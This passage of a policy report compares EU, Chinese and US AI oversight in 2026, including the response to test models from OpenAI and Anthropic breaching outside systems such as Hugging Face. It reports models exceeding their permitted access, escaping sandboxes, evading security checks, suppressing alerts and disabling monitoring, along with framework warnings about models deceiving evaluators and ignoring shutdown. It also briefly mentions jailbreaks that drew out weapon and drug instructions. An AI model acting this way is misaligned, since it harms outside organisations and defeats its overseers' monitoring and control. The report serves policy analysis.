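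Most of the requests were about training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, these went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries or joined the informal dialogues. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, put the number at about 20 in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had received separate questions about safety.

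### What happened to the training-data summaries

The summaries are a good early test of whether companies fulfil the purpose of a duty, because the public can read them. They are meant mainly to let people with rights over text, images or other data find out whether a company used their work.

The duty to publish began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring it. During that year, three companies that had signed the code released new models without meaningful summaries, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The group, which campaigns for more openness, also thought the official template was too weak because it accepted broad ranges instead of exact figures.

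Many more summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, counted 39 in early August and estimated that another 20 were missing. This fits the incentive theory, since the chance of a fine had risen during the year while the duty stayed the same.

AIAL graded 38 of the summaries, giving most of them a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The template called for the website domains a company had collected data from, but no company named specific sites. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions. A writer could not tell from such a summary whether the company had used her work.

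AIAL concluded that most providers were "trying to box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". The documents alone cannot establish that motive, and AIAL's grades reflect its own view of what the Act requires. Some omissions may also be legal. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL accepts that one summary might cover both if Sol was built on Luna. But a missing answer to a direct question in the template is hard to explain as an honest difference of interpretation.

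Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, which revealed differences between the models, whereas Google used one document for a broad group of models. The researchers found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although several other Chinese providers had recently released models.

The AI Office sent its first requests on training data to companies that had published no summary of it. That is a sensible place to start, since it is much easier to prove that a summary is missing than that it is inadequate. But if the AI Office never pursues inadequate summaries, companies will learn that a nearly empty one is enough. The office may already be raising this problem in its private dialogues.

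### Can the AI Office check what companies write?

The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more people for enforcement, but that depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the extra staff joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would grow from 72 people to only 110.

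Amendments to the Act in 2026 also added to the AI Office's workload by having it supervise AI products that run on their maker's own model and those inside the largest online platforms. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants early and active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right for safety, though it would leave less time to pursue missing summaries from smaller providers.

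The AI Office can get help from a panel of 60 independent scientists, whose formal alert about a model can lead to an evaluation. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

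The AI Office has too few people who can test models, so it has to rely on documents that companies write. Fines for misleading answers discourage lies, but an accurate document can still describe a badly chosen test. Until August 2026, the Commission could not demand to test a model itself. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to a new cyber model in May, while Anthropic, after four or five meetings, had not given access to its Mythos model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested.

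The Commission can now compel access, which answers the legal part of the objection, but the practical part will take longer to resolve. By September, it was building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It needs them because thieves could target a regulator that holds a copy of a dangerous model. Company staff can also report violations through a new confidential whistleblower tool, which may alert officials to problems that a company has left out of its documents.

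### Pressure to go easy

President Trump threatened retaliation over EU fines on American technology companies in early 2025. Virkkunen replied that the EU was simplifying its rules to become more competitive, not because of the United States. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

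The Commission fined Google after more than a year of American threats, which is evidence that the threats have not stopped it from acting. Its information requests to AI companies are weaker evidence, because sending them carries little risk for the EU. Withdrawing a leading American model would do much more harm, both to diplomatic relations and to the European businesses that use it.

A lack of fines in the first few months would not prove much either way. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining powers over large platforms under the Digital Services Act, but issued no fines under it in the first year. He thinks the early cases still made platforms take the rules more seriously.

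The EU's postponement of another part of the AI Act is a better reason for doubt. The main rules for high-risk systems, including some used in medicine and transport, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025, technology companies asked for a delay, and a Commission spokesperson answered that there was "no stopping the clock", as TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* reported. Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay. The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

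The delay can be explained without American pressure. Forty-five European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU kept the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the same package of amendments banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Even so, the Commission ruled out a delay and then proposed one, so companies have some reason to doubt its next firm deadline.

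### Before a model reaches the market

The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But some of the most serious risks can arise during that period, when a developer's staff use a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

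Some duties begin before a model is released. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and a signatory must complete its risk assessment before release. But Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers harm that a model causes during testing. California's otherwise weaker law is clearer on this point, because it requires large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally to the state.

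The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle might cover some of this work, since the Act arguably still applies to a company that keeps developing a model already on sale. The Act applies less clearly to a new model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The company could use that model for months, perhaps to build the next one, before the Commission had a clear right to test it.

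## China: registration, testing before release and state direction

Unlike EU law or any American state law, China's rules require companies to get official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. Officials can therefore stop a release without proving that anything has gone wrong. But the clearance process mainly tests the content a model produces. The rules on dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or escaping human control, are newer, and most are not yet binding.

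### How a chatbot gets approved

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They do not apply to companies that use a model only for research or sell it only to other businesses. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms before launching a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as a general chatbot. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) calls this a licensing requirement and says that no other country had one for such services.

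Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the registry, which is older than the chatbots, to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts and videos people see. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) explains that officials learned from these early rules which information was useful and which demands were technically feasible.

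*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets out what the assessment involves (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2026). The standard is formally only recommended, but its stated uses include filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval.

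The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then tests the model's outputs before any filter removes bad answers. At least 90% of the sampled outputs must be free of 31 kinds of risk, which range from content that undermines state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy.

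According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial compliance guide, the 90% test uses 1,000 questions, and a separate test uses 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those 300. The standard also requires the chatbot to answer every question that is neither obviously extreme nor an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content, so a company can't pass by making it refuse anything sensitive.

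A thousand questions are enough to measure typical behaviour. If they are a fair sample, a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing, while one that does so 92% of the time has about a 99% chance. But the test is poor at detecting rare, severe failures. A model that gave usable instructions for a weapon in one answer out of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of giving none during the test. A test of answers also cannot establish whether a model can break out of a computer system.

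Companies can also train their models for the test. The standard suggests that they build a bank of test questions, use it to improve the model and then test again, so the second result could overstate the improvement. Officials' own checks offer some protection against this. Singer and Sheehan report that specialist CAC teams audited companies, focusing strongly on how models answered politically sensitive questions.

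A company files through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national office completes the process. The product must then display the model's name and filing number. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services at the end of October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration because they run on a model that already has a filing. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that neither figure is a count of models or companies.

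Approvals have become much more frequent. The CAC accepted 64 services in 2023, 238 in 2024, and 133 in September and October 2026 alone. Companies may be better prepared, or officials may be checking less carefully. In the same two months, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing, although AI developers update their models often. Companies may be filing new versions as new services. If they aren't, many updates could be reaching the public under old approvals, which is the problem that arose with Google's Deep Think.

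Once the chatbot is running, the company has to label the chatbot's output. Since September 2025, the rules have required visible labels, such as a notice that AI made an image, and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

### Penalties and campaigns

A company that breaks the Interim Measures faces the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can also suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

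Suspension may worry a company more than most fines. If the illustrative company with $20 billion in revenue sold only in China, a month without sales would cost it more than the maximum EU fine for a company of its size.

The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says that the authorities shifted their focus in 2026 from writing rules to active supervision. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified that year, partly because of the labelling requirements. Labels are an easy place to start, as missing training-data summaries were for the EU's AI Office, because an inspector can spot a missing label without testing the model. Sanctions over labels are therefore good evidence that officials enforce rules when breaches are easy to see, but weak evidence that they enforce the other rules.

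Chinese enforcement also tends to come in campaigns, in which many agencies act at once after a signal from the leadership. Zhang's main example began on 2 November 2020, when financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans. The next day, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. About a week later, the competition regulator published draft guidelines for online platforms, and agencies responsible for areas from banking to education then took harsh action. Alibaba was fined $2.8 billion. The crackdown reduced the value of China's big technology companies by more than $1 trillion.

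AI companies have faced smaller campaigns of this kind. By February 2023, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. Punishment is very likely during a campaign, but a company deciding whether to cut corners between campaigns has much less to fear.

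### Rules on dangerous capabilities

On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions.

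The guidelines are also part of a growth plan. Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) connects them to a target of 70% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions. The Chinese government uses such opinions to tell agencies and companies what it expects, but they rarely create penalties of their own.

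China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would go further because companies would have to comply with it. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard includes tests that an agent can fail, it could do more for safety than all the other documents on dangerous capabilities.

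Chinese officials already have a detailed description of the dangers in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. The framework warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that ignored a command to shut down, and of others that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. The first version, in 2024, treated loss of control mainly as a possibility for future AI.

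The new version also has an appendix of practical advice. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, it recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve its high-risk actions. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework was not mandatory, though regulators might use it as a benchmark.

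The framework calls AI innovation and development the "first priority", but also gives safety and development equal weight. It lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips. This classification makes more sense in Chinese, where the word *anquan* means both safety and security. A company that says it takes *anquan* seriously may be referring to loss of control over a model, data leaks or banned political opinions.

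China's most specific limits on dangerous models concern exports. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed banning the export of 14 technologies and requiring export licences for another 26. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counts 23 of the 40 as involving AI. The bans would cover AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself, unless the technology is already public.

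Under the draft, a frontier model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion parameters (weights), or ranked in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold and only four had reached the second. A developer could avoid the second by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The third is harder to avoid, but officials may have trouble applying it because rankings differ and the draft does not specify which ones count.

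The licences may be a formality. Companies that publish a model's weights would get an "automatic licence", which a ministry spokesperson implied would be issued immediately. Foreign customers could still use Chinese frontier models over the internet without a licence. Colville thinks the ministries want to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but points out that they could later use the same system to delay or block a release.

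Export controls would also do little to protect people in China, since they don't stop a company from using a dangerous model at home. ChinaTalk divides the controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. A ban on exporting models that can copy themselves could still make people elsewhere safer, even if that isn't its purpose.

The table gives the status of each measure in late 2026.

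| Measure | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and registration of public chatbots | Content | Binding |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Deception | Binding |
| National standard for generative AI | Content and training data | Recommended, but used for filings |
| May 2026 policy on agents | Adoption and control of agents | Guidance |
| Mandatory agent safety standard | Agents | In drafting |
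| Framework 3.0 | All AI risks | Voluntary |
| Export bans and licences | Intellectual property and state security | Proposed; registration before export already required |

### Strict about speech, lenient about growth

The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, was much stricter than the final version. It required companies to ensure that everything their models produced was true and accurate, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had generated illegal content. Chinese scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. The final rules, released in July, required companies only to take appropriate measures towards accuracy and dropped the three-month deadline.

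Zhang sees the change as a signal to officials and judges to treat the industry leniently. She argues that the state is reluctant to regulate AI strictly because it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she said that Chinese law was strict only about speech and content, and that every successful AI company had a local government protecting it. She also warned that a serious abuse of AI could bring a sudden switch to tougher rules.

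Singer and Sheehan are less dismissive of the rules, which they call "still highly burdensome" even in their final form. They explain the leniency as part of a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel behind in technology, and tighten it again when they feel strong. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 came at a time of confidence, and the softer rules of 2023 followed the shock of ChatGPT. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored that confidence while the economy was still weak, so leaders now have reasons both to tighten control and to loosen it.

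This account fits the dates well, though it covers only a few cycles in less than a decade. It also explains why a company could face both demanding rules and gentle enforcement. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* similarly calls enforcement lax but predicts that the government will step in when a company or its product challenges the party's control. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard when companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

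Some evidence suggests that dangerous content has received less attention than political content. In an earlier article for the China Media Project, Colville described simple tricks that got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. One of the tricks had worked on ChatGPT three years before, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. The test was informal and the models are now old, so it can't establish how Chinese and American models compare today. But companies that had to screen their models for 31 kinds of risk should have caught such a well-known weakness.

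### What Chinese companies promise and publish

Around the time DeepSeek released R1, 17 Chinese companies (16 by Singer and Sheehan's count) signed domestic safety commitments. Singer and Sheehan find substantial similarities between these and the Seoul commitments. The companies had therefore publicly accepted that they should manage severe risks as well as political ones.

They have published little since then to show how they do it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had no public safety framework in June 2026. DeepSeek also released the weights of its V3.2 model without documenting any safety tests. It may test for dangerous abilities in private, but outsiders cannot check this. However, Colville reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was expanding its safety testing.

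China's political system does not prevent companies from publishing a framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a detailed one, which it wrote with Concordia AI. Officials could demand frameworks from every company. If they can make companies screen for dozens of kinds of unwelcome content, they can presumably make them test whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

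Companies may be waiting for the government to act first. Singer and Sheehan suggest that closer attention from the party has made developers more reluctant to depart from its unspoken norms, including on frontier safety. A company that published strict limits on its own models could embarrass its rivals or imply that official rules were inadequate. If that is the reason, the developers' silence reflects their need for the party's approval more than how much they care about safety.

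China also has a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its supporters launched in Paris in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI, but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home. It has strong government support but is not a regulator and cannot stop a model's release.

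### Oversight without independence

The best argument for the Chinese system is that it can act before harm occurs. In 2023, companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released several major products only after the rules took effect. Zhang notes that Chinese regulators moved far faster against technology companies than American and European regulators, who face slow legislatures and judicial review.

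Creative compliance is also riskier in China, because a company can't count on a court to uphold its clever reading of a rule against a regulator who disagrees. This should discourage the kind of scheme McBarnet found in British accounting.

But the same discretion lets officials ignore a rule when it becomes inconvenient. The CAC is not independent of the Communist Party, and its website names the party's central cyberspace office beside the state agency. Zhang finds that courts and agencies show their loyalty by responding to signals from the top leadership. If the leadership decided that a new model mattered more than a safety test, judges and newspapers could do little to force the CAC to act.

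Employees also have less freedom to speak. Some DeepSeek staff have reportedly handed over their passports because they know things that the government could classify as state secrets. An employee who found a dangerous flaw could perhaps report it to officials, but would take a serious risk by telling a journalist or a foreign researcher.

Companies influence the rules in China, as they did with the EU's code of practice. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the national standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Outsiders can compare the published drafts of both documents, but they have fewer ways to find out who asked for a change to the Chinese one.

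Defenders of the system can point to other fields that China has regulated well without independent regulators. Its civil nuclear industry has a good safety record by most accounts, and international inspectors visit some of its facilities. When local governments in the north hid air pollution to protect their factories, Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams. In both cases, however, inspectors with no stake in the plant could measure something definite, which is harder with AI. China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI developers.

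Open weights partly make up for this. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test many of the leading Chinese models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow downloads of their best models. A foreign laboratory can therefore look for flaws without the CAC's permission. But it can't see which dangers the company tested for, what officials asked about or how the company uses models it hasn't released. The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once people have copied it. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

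### A rule's purpose or the state's priorities

Chinese companies rarely have to choose between the letter and the spirit of rules on political content, because the leadership cares most about the purpose of those rules. In April 2018, app stores temporarily removed ByteDance's news app Toutiao for spreading content that officials considered inappropriate. The company blamed algorithms that recommended videos by popularity without judging their quality. The authorities made it use human reviewers alongside its algorithms and bring its content into line with socialist values. Companies learned that technical explanations would not excuse them from serving the purpose of a content rule.

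The purpose of a rule on severe risks can conflict with the state's priorities. Beijing wants rapid adoption of AI and encourages developers to release open models. Zhang argues that companies follow official priorities because doing so brings them support and protects them from regulators. A developer that withheld an open model because it might be misused would lose some of that support, and at present it would probably face no penalty for releasing the model.

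The companies' behaviour fits this explanation, since they screen content thoroughly and publish little about catastrophic risk. But they also had less computing power than their American rivals, and may have believed their models were not yet dangerous enough to need more attention to such risks. That belief became harder to defend in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

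Work on a mandatory standard for AI agents suggests that the state's priorities may also be changing. If the final standard is strict and officials enforce it, Chinese companies will probably take the danger seriously, and sooner than a court case could make an American company do so. Their caution would still depend on the leadership staying interested. A Chinese developer would give better evidence of commitment to a rule's purpose if it delayed a popular model because of a danger that officials had not yet raised, and published its reasons.

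## How three governments responded to the same incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies made their first disclosures nine days apart in July, so American, European and Chinese officials had to respond to the same events at about the same time.

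### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible and announced this on 21 July.

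OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. These details come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

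The number of known cases also grew. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had entered a few accounts on other companies' services. In late September it disclosed unexpected activity on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though it said the models had seen only public information. By November it had told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks.

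Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents by the next day, started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Disclosing the incidents counts in Anthropic's favour, because it could probably have stayed silent without anyone finding out. But the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic did not look for any until OpenAI's failure became public.

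In September, Anthropic reported that it had missed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew part of its explanation for the other three. In July it had called those three closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had stated that their targets were simulated. It now concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had behaved recklessly.

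Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator, so preparing for the review improved the company's account before the review began. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

Government testers had a similar problem. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests.

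### California sues under older laws

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI disclosed the incident, but state officials said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured, so the incident could qualify only under the law's narrow clause on models that deceive their developer.

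The incident arguably qualified. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, found that the models had evaded automated security checks, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But evading a check may not amount to deceiving the developer, and officials could also doubt that the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to qualify.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom for vetoing his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Whether or not that bill would have worked better, the legislature defined incidents in SB 53 so narrowly that a plain reading did not require OpenAI to report this one to the state. A company could therefore comply with the law without giving officials the kind of warning it was meant to provide.

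Attorney General Rob Bonta could act without an SB 53 report. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord the same day.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two older laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled customers and the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring while it tested dangerous models without enough of either. The second law prohibits public nuisances, which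 are activities that harm or endanger a whole community. Bonta argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

No court has ruled on any of this. If the deception claim succeeds, it will show that a company's voluntary assurances can have legal consequences even when the incident falls outside the AI safety law, which could lead companies to promise less.

Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according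 to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

That complaint has some merit, because Anthropic had incidents too and the suit names only OpenAI. But the allegation that OpenAI missed weeks of warnings gives the state a stronger case against OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had published less, Bonta might have had less evidence to use against it.

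The fine may be small, because the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could find more violations, for example by counting each customer who received a misleading statement. The state is also asking for a court order changing how OpenAI tests models and for any profits it made through unlawful conduct, and OpenAI probably has more to fear from these requests than from the fine.

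California also had financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone. AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. This money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but winning a case that seriously slowed the company down would be a harder test of the state's resolve.

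### Other states and the federal government

Republican attorneys general acted even sooner. On 3 August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they said the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

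A letter has little legal force, but Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. Bonta is a Democrat, so pressure on OpenAI came from both parties. He also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The summer's incidents probably made the inquiry more urgent. In mid-October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

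To use the law against unfair and deceptive practices here, the commission would have to connect a company's internal tests to consumer harm or to statements that misled consumers. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that companies should be liable for harm their AI tools cause. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of early October, the commission had not said whether it had found any violations.

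The White House, meanwhile, was working out how to learn about incidents. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton said setting up a process for reporting incidents was a priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He gave the example of a new disclosure from Anthropic, whose test models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. The department processed none of them.

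The task force later declared that reporting and fixing incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reports mention neither a way to monitor compliance nor a penalty. A company that wanted to comply would not know what counted as an incident or how soon to report it. Federal officials had made a similar demand without publishing rules when they restricted releases in June.

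### The EU asks for information

A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the incidents privately before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI must have told the Commission within about a day of finding the evidence against its own models. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that talks with both companies were already under way two days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act.

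Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough, and by mid-October had sent both companies requests for information as part of an inquiry into the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

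According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It sent two requests to each developer and received the answers on 24 November. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission learned more than Bonta did.

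On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. That was still its public position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

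### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research before release, which some lawyers think puts this testing outside the Commission's authority. OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. On a narrow reading of the Act, its duties never applied to that model.

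The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, as well as from selling them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could therefore count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The incidents also involved models other than the prototype, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, in Anthropic's incidents, some Claude models that the company describes as production models.

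This may not settle the matter, because Anthropic's incidents happened during its regular pre-release tests. A court might have to decide whether the duty applies to a developer that already sells advanced models in Europe, or to each model only once it is on sale. The companies could also point out that the Hugging Face attack took place before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began, although the duties had applied for a year.

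Both sides can appeal to the law's purpose. Legislators presumably included the exemption so that researchers could experiment without asking regulators for permission, but presumably did not intend to let a company endanger outsiders just because the model responsible was not for sale. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the code of practice, which calls for interpretation according to purpose, so a defence based only on the exemption's wording would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

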